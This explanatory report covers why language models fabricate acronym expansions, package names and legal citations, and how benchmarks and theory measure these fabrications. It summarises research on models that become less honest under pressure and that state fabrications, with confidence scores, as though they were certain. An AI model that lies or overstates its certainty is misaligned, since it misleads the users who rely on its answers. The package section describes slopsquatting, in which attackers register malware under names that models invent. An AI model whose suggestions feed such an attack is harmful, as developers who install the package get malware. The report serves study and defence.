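# Why language models invent acronym expansions and technical facts, and whether they can be trained to say they do not know

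## What counts as a fabricated expansion or technical fact

A large language model is a program trained on a vast body of text to predict how a given text continues. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek run on these models. They rarely get wrong facts that appear often in print, such as the capital of a country, but on more specialized topics they sometimes produce fluent but false statements, which researchers call hallucinations. These can involve many kinds of technical detail, including the full phrase behind an abbreviation (its expansion), the name of a software package, the title of a cited paper, or a version number.

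On 11 November 2025, researchers at OpenAI and the Georgia Institute of Technology asked three assistants "What does PGGB stand for?" and later published the answers in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026). ChatGPT, running GPT-5, gave "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth" as one of the most common meanings. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave "Privately Held Global Growth and Income Fund" and added that the fund trades on the New York Stock Exchange. DeepSeek, in its DeepThink reasoning mode, began with "Of course!" and gave "Perfect Guard Group Buy". None of the three searched the web, either because they had no search tool or did not use it.

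All three expansions are wrong. Claude's does not fit the letters because it has no B, and it contradicts itself by placing a "privately held" fund on a public exchange. None of the assistants said it did not know the abbreviation or asked where the user had seen it.

### How a model arrives at an answer

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every possible next token. Software then picks one token, appends it and runs the model again, so the probability of a whole answer is a product of single steps:

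p(w₁ w₂ … wₙ) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

Sampling means picking tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, so a model can answer the same question differently on different tries. In a 2025 preprint, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai's team asked an open-source model for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the true date is in autumn.

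To produce each token, the model computes long lists of numbers in successive layers. Researchers can examine these lists, called internal states, for information that the written answer lacks.

*Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them* (Horokh and Rizzo, 2026), a set of notes on a lecture that Kalai gave at MIT, describes the usual stages of training. Pretraining adjusts the model until it assigns high probability to the tokens that come next in a large corpus. Running the resulting predictor repeatedly yields a base model, a rudimentary chatbot. Post-training uses examples and rewards to turn the base model into an assistant, and one of its aims is to reduce hallucinations. Pretraining favours text that resembles the corpus, and it does not check whether that text is true. When the corpus mentions a fact once or never, a false sentence can resemble the corpus as well as the true one.

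A model can answer a factual question correctly, answer it wrongly, or abstain, which means declining to answer for lack of knowledge (as distinct from refusing a harmful request). A diagram by Kalai and colleagues gives one example of each for PGGB: "Production Guild of Great Britain", a version of DeepSeek's phrase, and "I don't know". The proportions vary widely between models. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and abstained on 63.2%. OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly, and abstained on 2.6%. The two models look fairly close if only correct answers are counted.

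### What separates a fabrication from other errors

A fabrication is a specific, plausible, false statement that a model produces without the knowledge to support it. Readers can easily see whether a statement is specific and plausible, and they can usually use a reference work to check whether it is false. Showing that the model lacked the knowledge is harder, because nobody can look up what knowledge it contains.

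In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) propose a behavioural check. They repeat a question with different wording, instructions and sampling settings, but never add a hint. If the model answers any version correctly, it had access to the fact and its first answer was a slip. People make similar slips. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many say two, although they know that the ark was Noah's. If the model answers no version correctly but sounds confident throughout, Kim and colleagues call the error a confabulation, which is close to what this report calls a fabrication.

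Kim and colleagues ran the check on two fairly small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. Of the questions the models first got wrong, 62% were slips, 36% were confabulations, and 2% were expressions of uncertainty. The share of slips is probably too high. For the median slip, Gemma answered only 17% of the rephrasings correctly and Llama 13%, and a model that guesses anew each time has many chances to be right once. Kim and colleagues treat their count of confabulations as an upper bound, since more rephrasings can only move a question from confabulation to slip. That reasoning holds if one correct answer proves knowledge, which is doubtful for questions with few possible answers.

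The PGGB test is incomplete by this standard. Kalai and colleagues print only one answer per assistant, so we know the answers are false but can only reasonably infer that the assistants lacked the knowledge. Horokh and Rizzo record a similar trial on an older model, Claude Sonnet 4, which produced "Post Graduate Guidance Bureau" and also "Pacific Gas and Electric Company (PG&E)". The bureau does not exist, but the power company does, under a slightly different abbreviation, so the second answer looks more like a confusion between similar names than an invention.

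A copied misconception, by contrast, is a falsehood that circulates among people and appears in the training text, where the model learns it as it learns anything else. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) recounts that scores on TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around popular misconceptions, at first fell as models grew, because larger models repeated the misconceptions more often, and then rose again with even larger models. Cleaner training text would help against copied misconceptions. It would help much less against "Perfect Guard Group Buy", which a model can produce without a false source.

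A model can also give an outdated answer, such as naming last year's release as the newest version of a package, which was true when its training text was written. The check by Kim and colleagues counts this stale answer as a confabulation, because no rephrasing will recover a fact that postdates the training data. The two need different remedies, since attaching a date to the answer would fix only the stale one.

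Sometimes a model's answer has to be judged against a text the user supplied. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) gives the example of a model that receives a passage placing Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street. When asked where Holmes lives, the model replies that he is fictional and has no real address. The reply is wrong because it contradicts the passage, even though it is true of the real world. Similarly, a model that gives the wrong expansion for an abbreviation that the user's document spells out has misread its input.

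Ren and colleagues define lying as making a statement that differs from what the model believes, with the intent that the receiver accept it as true. To find the belief, they ask about the same fact three times in neutral terms. If the answers disagree, they record that the model has no belief, so nothing it says on the matter can count as a lie. By this rule, an assistant that gave a new expansion of PGGB each time it was asked would not be lying. Evidence also suggests that factual error and lying respond to different things. Across 27 models, factual accuracy rose strongly with training compute (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty under pressure tended to fall (−0.60). A model could still misrepresent how sure it is without lying in this sense, for instance if its internal states marked a name as unfamiliar while its answer sounded certain.

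### Tracing errors back to the training text

*HALoGEN* (Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 10,923 prompts in nine tasks, including writing Python code, finding scientific references and summarising news. Software splits each response into small units, such as an imported package or a cited title, and checks each unit against a fixed source, such as the Python Package Index for packages or the search engine Semantic Scholar for papers. The team collected about 150,000 responses from 14 models of the GPT-4 and Llama 3 generation, which newer models have since replaced. For GPT-4, 4% of package imports failed the check. The figure that drew most attention, 86%, comes from yes-or-no questions with a justification, such as whether 7411 is prime, so it is weak evidence about invented names.

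The researchers then searched large text collections for the false claims and sorted the errors into three types. In a Type A error, the training text contained the correct fact but the model still got it wrong. Type A errors were common when models named the colleges that US senators had attended. In a Type B error, the text contained the false claim itself, or a claim that became false when taken out of context. In a Type C error, the text contained neither the correct fact nor the false one, and the model had overgeneralised. Invented meetings between historical figures who were never alive at the same time seldom had a basis in the text, since the two names rarely occurred in the same document.

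More surprisingly, between 38% and 72% of the distinct "hallucinated" package names, depending on the model, appeared in the text collections. Some were private modules in somebody's own code, functions inside other packages, or discontinued packages. Others are listed in the index under a different name. For example, rest_framework was flagged, but programmers type that name to import a well-known web toolkit that the index lists as djangorestframework. The counts are small (21 of 29 names for the highest figure), and only one of the eight models, OLMo, has public training data. For the others, the team searched public collections as stand-ins, so a name they didn't find may still have been in the real training text.

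Ravichander and colleagues use the word "fabrication" only for Type C errors. The definition above is broader because it depends on what the model retained from its training text. A fact may appear in the corpus without the model retaining it in usable form, and in that case a Type A error is also a fabrication. Type B errors have to be judged case by case. For example, a model that presents my_class as an installable package has copied the string from somewhere, but the claim that it can be installed is new.

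### Hard cases

PGGB has several real meanings. One is the Production Guild of Great Britain, the film and television guild in Kalai's diagram. Another is the PanGenome Graph Builder, a tool for comparing many genomes at once, which *Building pangenome graphs* (Garrison, Guarracino and colleagues, 2024) described in *Nature Methods* a year before the test. The US National Institutes of Health offer the tool to their researchers, as documented in NIH's *PGGB on Biowulf*. A third is Pan Galactic Gargle Blaster, a program for improving digital music files, reviewed in Audio Bacon's *Review PGGB Your Personal Music Upscaler*. Without context, the question therefore has at least three correct answers, and a marking key with only one of them would score the other two as errors. The assistants' answers match none of the three. If the user had mentioned genomes, "Production Guild of Great Britain"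 would have been wrong too, but as a bad choice among known meanings rather than as a fabrication. ChatGPT correctly said that PGGB can stand for different things depending on context, but this expressed doubt about which meaning applied, when it should have expressed doubt about the expansion it gave next.

An expansion that is right by luck is not a fabrication, because it is true, but the model produces it in the same way as a fabrication, and graders mark it correct. Sampling the model repeatedly can expose a lucky guess, because a known expansion tends to recur across samples, while a lucky one tends not to. A model can also infer an expansion from context, which falls between luck and knowledge. For example, a user who asks about "the PGGB tool for pangenome graphs" has supplied the words behind three of the four letters, so a model that completes the phrase correctly has worked from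 evidence.

A guess that the model labels as a guess is not a fabrication, provided that the label attaches to the guess itself. Kim and colleagues count "I am not sure but maybe ..." as expressed uncertainty, together with plain abstention, because it warns the reader. They surveyed 24 researchers who had published on hallucination, and 23 said that expressed uncertainty should be kept apart from confabulation, but only four said that their own work had done so. When one of the instructions in the check allowed the model to say "I don't know", confabulations fell from 36% to 4% of the wrong answers and expressions of uncertainty rose from 2% to 32%. A single admission of uncertainty under any of the wordings was enough to reclassify a question, so the figures show that the models could express doubt on these questions, not that they usually would. Kalai and colleagues concede that a labelled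 guess fits awkwardly into the three outcomes, since a grader still has to mark it as one of them.

A user may also ask the model to invent something, such as a name for a new club that shortens to PGGB. "Perfect Guard Group Buy" would be a poor suggestion but not a false one. It would become a fabrication if the model presented it as a name already in use. The survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) separates creativity from hallucination because creative text does not necessarily violate accuracy, and HALoGEN excludes creative tasks.

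### Why acronyms invite fabrication

An acronym's initials fix the number of words in the expansion and the first letter of each, and the field, if the user names one, narrows the vocabulary, but many phrases still fit. Ten suitable words for each of four letters already make 10,000 combinations, and a model that has learned how technical names sound can produce any of them fluently. Package names, citations and version numbers similarly have a fixed format but arbitrary content.

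There are also a huge number of obscure acronyms. Barnett and Doubleday (2020), in *The growth of acronyms in the scientific literature*, counted 1.1 million different acronyms in the titles and abstracts of health and medical papers from 1950 to 2019. Thirty per cent occurred only once, and another 49% between two and ten times. Many appeared without a definition, so a model's training text can contain the letters but not the phrase they stand for. Common acronyms are often ambiguous. UA, for example, has 18 meanings in medicine alone.

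Acronyms are so abundant that readers lose the usual grounds for suspecting an invented one. Authors have used 94% of all possible three-letter combinations at least once, so an unfamiliar string very probably does stand for something, and an expansion that fits the letters looks like confirmation. Readers also can't judge an expansion by how natural it sounds. "Post Graduate Guidance Bureau" sounds like a plausible university office and fits the letters PGGB, but "Pan Galactic Gargle Blaster", a drink from a comic science-fiction novel, is the name of a real program.

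## How often models invent acronyms, package names and citations

### Abbreviations in code and medicine

Programmers often shorten names in code, writing wt for "wait time" or vb for "view box", and anyone new to the code has to work out what the letters stand for. In *Evaluating and Improving ChatGPT-Based Expansion of Abbreviations*, Jiang, Liu and Zhang (2024) tested GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, on 2,253 abbreviations that human experts had already expanded. The prompt contained the name from the code, a few worked examples and an instruction to expand every abbreviation without explanation. GPT-4o expanded 1,379 correctly and 781 wrongly, and left 93 unexpanded. A specialised program, tfExpander, which searches a map of related names in the same software, expanded 2,005 correctly and 174 wrongly.

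Many of GPT-4o's errors, like the answers about PGGB, are fluent phrases that fit the letters. It expanded wt as "waterTemperature" and se, which stood for "ScriptingEnvironment", as "searchEngine". Jiang and colleagues accepted only exact matches with the reference, so 93 of the 781 errors were synonyms or other forms of the right word. The other 688 had a different meaning, and 665 of those were unrelated to the surrounding code. A few expansions did not fit the letters. For example, GPT-4o expanded dtde as "dragDropEnd", which has no T.

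The experiment forced GPT-4o to guess, because nobody can tell from the letters alone what a particular programmer meant by wt, and the prompt gave the model no way to reply that several readings were possible. When Jiang and colleagues added the three lines of code before and after each abbreviation, wrong expansions fell from 781 to 231, so most of the errors came from missing context. Supplying the whole file helped less (361 wrong), even though it included the same lines, and it turned 53 correct expansions into wrong ones. The team then asked again about abbreviations the model had skipped and threw out any expansion that did not contain the abbreviation's letters in order. That left 179 wrong expansions, about as many as tfExpander produced. GPT-4o had answered without the context anyway, and the 93 abbreviations it left alone were mostly oversights, since it expanded 62 of them when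 the researchers pointed them out.

Medical acronyms have established meanings, and a wrong reading can hurt a patient. *PLACID* (Aithal, Kotz and Mitchell, 2026) recounts a case in which a clinician read "CA" as cardiac arrest instead of cancer, and staff began resuscitation. The study tested small models, with roughly 2 to 10 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which a hospital can run on its own computers without sending patient records elsewhere. The test sentences came from abstracts of medical papers.

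On 2,026 sentences with one acronym each, Apple's on-device model picked out the acronym 98.8% of the time. The models were much worse at expanding it. The best of the four general-purpose models, Mistral 7B, scored about 0.66 out of 1. The score measures how much the wording overlaps with the reference, so a partly right expansion earns partial credit. Depending on the model, 591 to 886 of the expansions (29% to 44%) scored 0.3 or less.

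Models with extra medical training reached about 0.81. The two scores come from different conditions, because the second test named the acronym in the prompt and used a larger set of sentences. Within that test, though, the medical models also did better than the general ones. The prompts also asked for a confidence score, and some models gave 98% for expansions that were completely wrong. But when MedGemma, a medical model, met "SP" in a sentence about staff checking cardiac devices, it wrote that the context did not settle the acronym's meaning.

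### Software packages

An invented package name can do more damage than a wrong expansion, because a developer may install whatever the name points to. Python programmers usually install packages from the public registry PyPI, and JavaScript programmers from npm. Anyone with an email address can upload a package to either registry under an unused name. This allows an attack that security researchers call slopsquatting. The attacker asks a model for code many times, notes which packages it makes up, uploads malicious software under those names and waits for a developer who gets the same suggestion to install it.

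Spracklen and colleagues presented the first large count of invented package names at USENIX Security in 2025. They generated 576,000 code samples with 16 models from 2023 and 2024. On average, 5.2% of the packages that commercial models mentioned did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open models. In total, the models invented 205,474 different names. In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (April 2026), Churilov ran the same prompts on five newer models: Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini. Across 199,840 responses, the share of invented packages ranged from 3.6% to 5.0%.

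DeepSeek V3.2, the only open model of the five, had a rate of 4.8%, so the gap between open and commercial models had closed, at least among leading ones. The lowest commercial rate had barely changed, from 3.59% for GPT-4 Turbo two years earlier to 3.63% in 2026. The true 2026 rates may be somewhat higher, because the prompts had been public since January 2025 and could have been in the newer models' training data. Churilov also ran GPT-5.4-mini at its lowest reasoning setting to save money, and stronger models have come out since.

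Smaller models still do much worse. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports an average package hallucination rate of 24.7% for Python across eight models, some of them tiny. One model with 1.5 billion parameters named 100,896 packages, and nearly half of them did not exist.

All these rates depend heavily on what counts as invented. A Python program can import modules that come with the language and are not in the registry. If a checker counts those as invented, the 24.7% becomes 32.3%. Many packages also have one name in the registry and another in code, which affected HALoGEN and made Churilov's first figures too high. In November 2026 Churilov removed such names and checked the rest against the live registries, counting a name as absent only if two separate lookups failed on two occasions at least 12 hours apart. The rates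 for all five models dropped by about a fifth.

The ranking of the models also depends on the denominator. GPT-5.4-mini had the highest rate per package mentioned (5.0%) but the lowest per response (2.2%), because it declined or returned no usable code for 31.5% of the prompts. A response without code cannot contain an invented package, but it doesn't help the developer either.

The three assistants asked about PGGB gave three different answers, but models often agree on package names that don't exist. All five of Churilov's models invented the same 104 names, 54 of which were one character away from a real package. Churilov suggests two causes. Tutorials may refer to a package by an informal name, and every model developer then collects those tutorials as training text. Models may also extend a naming convention too far. For instance, code for the web framework Ember refers to modules such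 as @ember/service, but Ember ships these inside its main package, so nobody can install them separately. Shared names would be especially useful to an attacker, who could catch users of several assistants by registering one package.

So far, few people seem to have exploited these invented names. Of 2,282 names, 25 appeared in the registries within about six months, and Churilov could confirm malware in only one. Some of the others may belong to researchers or to defenders who reserved the names. However, the models also recommended at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the registries took them down.

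In those experiments, the model was the first to mention the package. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) describes what happens when the user names a package that does not exist. One prompt asked for help with a nonexistent npm package called dotenv-vault-lite and mentioned a deadline. Sixteen of 17 models answered as if the package were real. DeepSeek V3.2 supplied an install command, a list of options and a security tip. MiniMax-M3, which had the lowest hallucination rate in that study, answered a similar question by attributing an imaginary package to Microsoft, which gave the reader a reason not to check.

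This is much closer to asking what PGGB stands for, because both questions imply that the thing exists and the model only has to supply the details. The result for dotenv-vault-lite comes from a single prompt, so it doesn't establish a general rate of 94%. But it suggests that a model that rarely invents packages on its own can still describe a nonexistent one at length when a user assumes it exists.

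### Court filings

Lawyers and people representing themselves have submitted many invented citations to courts. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* is a public database of decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on material invented by AI. Most involve fake citations, but some involve other kinds of AI-generated argument. Vaquill, a company that writes about legal technology, recorded 2,184 cases in the database as of 10 October 2026, 1,492 of them in the United States. An earlier version of Charlotin's page listed 1,352 cases in total.

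The database does not measure how often models invent citations, because nobody knows how many filings people have prepared with AI. It misses every fake citation that no judge noticed, and some additions may be older decisions that came to light late. Charlotin also includes a few decisions in which the use of AI was alleged but never confirmed. The total does show that people with a professional duty to check citations regularly miss plausible inventions. Specialised legal tools that look up real documents also hallucinate. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* cites a 2025 study that found rates of 17% to 33% for these tools.

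### Short factual questions

To measure whether a model abstains when it can't answer correctly, a test has to record both its abstentions and its errors. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, built a benchmark for this purpose. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes its 6,000 questions, which cover 42 topics in six fields: business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. Each question has one short, exact answer, such as a name, a date or a number. The marking is strict about identifiers. If the right answer is version 1.5.0 of a software package, "1.5" is marked wrong.

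A program built on OpenAI's GPT-5 drafted questions from facts in official documentation and other authoritative publications, then revised or deleted those that were ambiguous or too easy. For example, a question about which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law had too many possible answers, so the program narrowed it to a Privy Council case decided in 2020. It deleted a question about when the Python 3.13 documentation was last modified, since that tests knowledge of a web page more than of Python. Jackson and colleagues checked that the questions were hard enough by trying them on models from several companies. The scores therefore describe performance on difficult questions, and models make far fewer mistakes on ordinary ones. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that questions written by GPT-5 may favor models from its own family.

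The models have no search tool and no documents during the test. Jackson and colleagues argue that remembered knowledge matters even for a model that can search, partly because it needs to understand an acronym to search for the right thing. In AI software, for example, MCP means Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to outside tools. A model that knew only the older meaning, Microsoft Certified Professional, could search for certification exams instead.

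The instructions tell the model to give only the answer, but to say so if it doesn't know or needs more context, because that is better than a wrong answer. A second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, compares each response with the reference and marks it correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. If c, p, i and a are the numbers of responses in these four groups, then:

accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)

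net score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

The paper calls the net score the Omniscience Index. It runs from −100 to 100, and a model that abstains on every question gets 0. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all responses that aren't correct, including abstentions.

In November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero, so a model that abstained on every question would have come fourth. GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, tied with Grok 4 for the highest accuracy, at 39%, but its hallucination rate was 81%. This means it gave wrong answers to 81% of the 61% of questions it didn't get fully right, or about 49% of all questions, despite the instruction. Its net score works out to about −10. Claude 4.1 Opus came first with a net score of 4.8. It was slightly less accurate than GPT-5, at 36%, but a similar calculation puts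 its wrong answers at about 31%. Claude 4.5 Haiku was much less accurate, at 16%, but its hallucination rate of 26% implies wrong answers to only about 22% of the questions.

Models have improved a great deal since then. In late 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 ranks first on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, with an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67. The old and new scores are not directly comparable, because version 1.1, launched in October 2026, leaves out questions that had become too easy to separate the models. This change lowered most models' scores, so it cannot explain the rise. The rise also does not seem to come from models memorising the public questions, since net scores on the public and private questions differed by only 0.2 points on average across 86 models.

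Claude Fable 5.2 still guesses fairly often when it lacks the answer. It answered 79% of questions correctly, and its net score (the percentage correct minus the percentage wrong) was 67, so it answered 12% wrongly. Its hallucination rate, which is wrong answers as a share of all responses that were not correct, is therefore 12 out of 21, or about 57%. Both scores are rounded, and the rounding alone would allow anything from 51% to 63%. Two Gemini 4 models share the lowest rate in the ranking, 4%, followed by LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model, at 8%.

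The most accurate model has a much higher rate than a tiny one, which may seem odd. The table below compares Claude Fable 5.2 with two imaginary models, each asked 100 questions. For simplicity, it counts partially correct answers as abstentions.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Net score | Hallucination rate | Wrong, as a share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (derived) | 79 | 12 | 9 | 67 | 57% | 13% |
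| Imaginary mid-sized model | 40 | 12 | 48 | 28 | 20% | 23% |
| Imaginary tiny model | 3 | 8 | 89 | −5 | 8% | 73% |

Claude Fable 5.2 and the mid-sized model give the same number of wrong answers, but Claude's hallucination rate is nearly three times as high because that number is divided by 21 chances to abstain rather than 60. The tiny model has a very low rate because it abstains on almost everything, but the answers it does give are usually wrong. The last column, which is not among the benchmark's three headline measures, is more useful for judging how far to trust an answer. The hallucination rate is more useful for the narrower question of whether a model abstains when it should.

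The low rate of the Gemini 4 models has a drawback too. A rate of 4% means they answered at most about 4% of all questions wrongly, a third of the figure for Claude Fable 5.2. But the three highest net scores, the lowest of which is 64, all belong to settings of Claude Fable 5.2, so neither Gemini model can have scored above 64. They therefore answered at most about 66% of the questions correctly, and abstained or gave a partial answer on at least 32%. They would probably have got some of the questions they abstained on right, but it is impossible to tell how many from these scores.

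### Longer answers with citations

AA-Omniscience makes it easy to abstain, because each question is about one fact and the instructions invite the model to say it does not know. People also ask for explanations several paragraphs long, with sources, and then ask follow-up questions. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark built around such conversations, with 950 opening questions about legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. A second model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, and each question comes with an instruction to cite a source for every factual claim.

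In law, research and medicine, an automated judge takes up to five claims from each answer, looks for the cited sources and reads them, including PDFs. A claim counts as hallucinated if the source does not exist or does not support it. Programming answers seldom cite anything, so the judge checks them for nonexistent packages, imports and functions, and fails the whole response if it finds one. The coding figures below are therefore shares of responses, while the others are shares of claims. The paper dates from February 2026, and newer models have since replaced the ones it tested.

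| Hallucination rate in HalluHard (%) | GPT-5.2-thinking | GPT-5.2-thinking with web search | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 with web search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 33.5 | 35.6 | 44.8 | 33.0 |
| Research | 75.3 | 52.6 | 84.0 | 29.6 |
| Medicine | 74.0 | 48.8 | 85.6 | 29.2 |
| Coding | 32.2 | 15.8 | 25.7 | 29.0 |
| Average | 53.8 | 38.2 | 60.0 | 30.2 |

Most of the failures in research and medicine involve real sources that do not support the claim. On the research questions, Claude Opus 4.5 without web search had a problem with the reference itself in 38.6% of claims, but in 83.9% the source did not support what the model had written. One model, for example, cited the real paper that introduced SimpleQA and wrote that the benchmark covers time-sensitive knowledge, but the paper requires answers that do not change over time. A true claim also counts as a failure if the model cites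 the wrong source for it, so these percentages are not directly comparable with the share of wrong answers in AA-Omniscience.

Web search cut bad references from 38.6% to 7.0% of claims for Claude Opus 4.5, and from 28.1% to 6.4% for GPT-5.2-thinking. Unsupported content fell less, especially for GPT-5.2-thinking, where it dropped only from 73.8% to 51.6%. Fan and colleagues think this is partly because the models could not open many of the PDFs they found, so they had the right title without the text. A lawyer who checked only whether a cited case exists would therefore miss many of the remaining errors. With search, Claude Opus 4.5 did slightly worse on coding, as did GPT-5.2-thinking on law.

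The automated judge also makes mistakes. Fan and colleagues compared it with two human annotators on about 120 claims from ten responses. It agreed with their joint verdict on 97% of references but only 88% of content judgements. The two humans agreed with each other on 92.5% of content judgements. The judge is accurate enough to distinguish a rate of 30% from one of 60%, but its errors may account for small differences between models.

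Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first answer appeared again later in the conversation, because the model's input includes its own earlier replies. Hallucination rates tended to rise from one turn to the next in law, research and medicine, but fell in programming, where users usually start with a broad request and then move on to fixing a particular function.

Fan and colleagues also ran a smaller test with 350 short questions. Some were about artworks and research papers the team had made up, and others were about real but obscure ones, such as a painting in a local gallery or a paper with fewer than 50 citations. The models abstained more often on the made-up items and gave more wrong answers about the obscure ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that obscure items appear in the training text often enough to encourage a guess but too rarely to support a correct answer,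 while made-up items don't appear at all.

Two differences may explain why 16 models nevertheless accepted dotenv-vault-lite, which was also made up. Its name is assembled from the names of real packages, so parts of it would have been familiar, and the user was asking for help with a task, not whether the package existed. PGGB is probably closer to the obscure paintings than to the made-up ones, since it has real meanings and a model may well have seen one of them once or twice.

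## Facts seen once in training, and why they come out as fabrications

A model trained only on true statements can still write false ones. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) explains why, using the example of a post about a woman who ate a tuna sandwich at a particular restaurant last Tuesday. People often write such posts, so a program that predicts text well has to give them a fair amount of probability. This helps a phone keyboard suggest "sandwich" after "tuna". But if the same program writes its own posts, almost all of them will be false, because most combinations of person, food, place and day never happened.

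Kalai and Vempala call such facts arbitrary, meaning that nobody can work them out from the rest of the training text. The argument does not apply to systematic facts, which follow from a rule. For example, a model can learn that 572 is less than 120,523 even if nobody has ever written that down.

### Estimating what the training text leaves out

The argument starts from what statisticians call the missing mass, which is the probability that the next item drawn will be one the sample does not contain. Alan Turing devised a way to estimate it as the share of the sample that consists of items occurring exactly once, and I. J. Good published the method in 1953.

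Suppose someone collects 1,000 glossary entries at random, and 200 of them explain an acronym that no other entry in the collection explains. If we set one entry aside at random, the chance that the other 999 do not explain its acronym is exactly 20%. A new entry drawn at random from the same source would be compared with 1,000 entries instead of 999, so the chance that its acronym is new is also about 20%.

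A model that imitates this source closely will therefore devote about 20% of its output to acronyms outside the collection. For those acronyms it cannot tell true expansions from false ones, and there are far more false ones, so nearly all of that 20% will be wrong. Kalai and Vempala turn this reasoning into a bound that holds with a probability of at least 99%:

hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (true facts / possible false ones) − 7/√n

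Here n is the number of training documents, and miscalibration is how far the model's probabilities differ from those of the source. The last two terms are small when the training set is large and false statements vastly outnumber true ones.

The proof assumes that the training text has no errors, that each document states at most one fact, and that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. It also leaves out questions and abstentions, because the model generates text without a prompt. The result therefore doesn't directly apply when a user asks what PGGB stands for.

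### Judging answers and producing them

The preprint *Why Language Models Hallucinate* and the 2026 paper by Kalai and colleagues add questions and abstentions to the argument. They also extend it to other kinds of error by comparing the task of producing an answer with that of judging one.

The judging task, called "Is it valid?", is a test with two kinds of item. Half the items are questions paired with valid answers from the training text. The other half are questions paired with wrong answers picked at random. Any language model can take this test. We look up the probability the model gives to each answer and count the answer as "valid" if the probability is above 1/K, where K is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has. For birthdays, K is 364. Kalai and colleagues prove that

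error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − (most valid answers to any question) / K − δ

The error rate on the left is how often the model writes a wrong answer, and the misclassification rate is how often it gets a test item wrong. δ, explained below, measures calibration.

The factor of two comes from the two ways to fail an item. One is for the model to accept a wrong answer, which means giving it a probability above 1/K. Wrong answers make up half the test items and are spread over at least K possibilities, so each one accounts for at most 1/(2K) of the items for its question. The model therefore writes that wrong answer at least twice as often as it appears on the test.

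In the other case, the model rejects a valid answer because it gives that answer a low probability. Suppose such answers make up 20% of the real text, and so 10% of the test. About 20% of a calibrated model's output also consists of low-probability answers. Very little of that output can be valid, because each question has few valid answers and each of these has a probability of at most 1/K. The rest is errors, so the error rate is close to 20%, again twice the 10% on the test. The two correction terms in the formula cover the small valid part and any gap between the model's 20% and the text's.

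The bound is useful because researchers already understand why classifiers fail. Spelling follows patterns, so a good classifier can tell "Greetings" from "Greatings", and the bound does not imply that a model must misspell. No pattern links a person's name to a birthday, so a classifier can do no better than a coin toss on birthdays that the training text never mentions. It misclassifies half of them, and the bound doubles that rate, which puts the model's error rate on those birthdays near 100%.

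### Why pretraining keeps δ small

To define δ, take all the answers to which the model gives a probability above 1/K, and call this set T. Let p̂(T) be the share of the model's own output that falls in T, and p(T) the share of the training text that does. Then

δ = |p̂(T) − p(T)|

An auditor could estimate δ by sampling training text and model output and comparing the fraction of each that is above the threshold.

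To make a model assign high probability to its training text, pretraining minimises a loss, which is the average of −ln p̂(x) over that text. Suppose T makes up 40% of the text but only 30% of the model's output, so that δ is 0.10. We could multiply the model's probability for everything in T by some number s, and then scale all the probabilities so that they still add up to 1. In the simplest case, without questions, this changes the loss by

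−p(T) ln s + ln(1 + (s − 1) p̂(T))

At s = 1, the slope of this expression is p̂(T) − p(T), or −0.10, so a slightly larger s would lower the loss. The best value, about 1.56, raises the model's share to 40%. The size of the slope is exactly δ, so a model with a large δ can easily lower its loss by adjusting s, and training tends to make that adjustment. This reasoning assumes that the model is flexible enough to make the adjustment and that training gets close to a minimum.

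A model can have a small δ and know very little. One that gave every possible text the same probability would have a δ of zero. δ also differs from confidence calibration, which compares the confidence a model states, such as "70% sure", with how often it is right. A base model can have a δ of zero without ever stating a confidence. If it gives each of 365 dates the same probability of being someone's birthday, its probabilities accurately reflect its ignorance. But the software then picks one date, and the reader sees it stated with no sign of that uncertainty.

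*Why Language Models Hallucinate* reproduces results from OpenAI's tests of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions. The base model was well calibrated, but calibration worsened after reinforcement learning. The tests compared the model's probabilities for A, B, C and D with how often each was right, so they support the general picture but did not measure δ.

### The singleton theorem

For arbitrary facts, Kalai and colleagues derive a more concrete bound. In their setting, each question has one right answer, which chance picks from a list of equally likely candidates. The training text either gives the right answer or abstains. A question is a singleton if exactly one training example answers it, and the singleton rate, sr, is the number of singletons divided by the number of training examples, N. With a probability of at least 99%,

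err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where err is the error rate and |E_c| is the number of wrong answers to question c.

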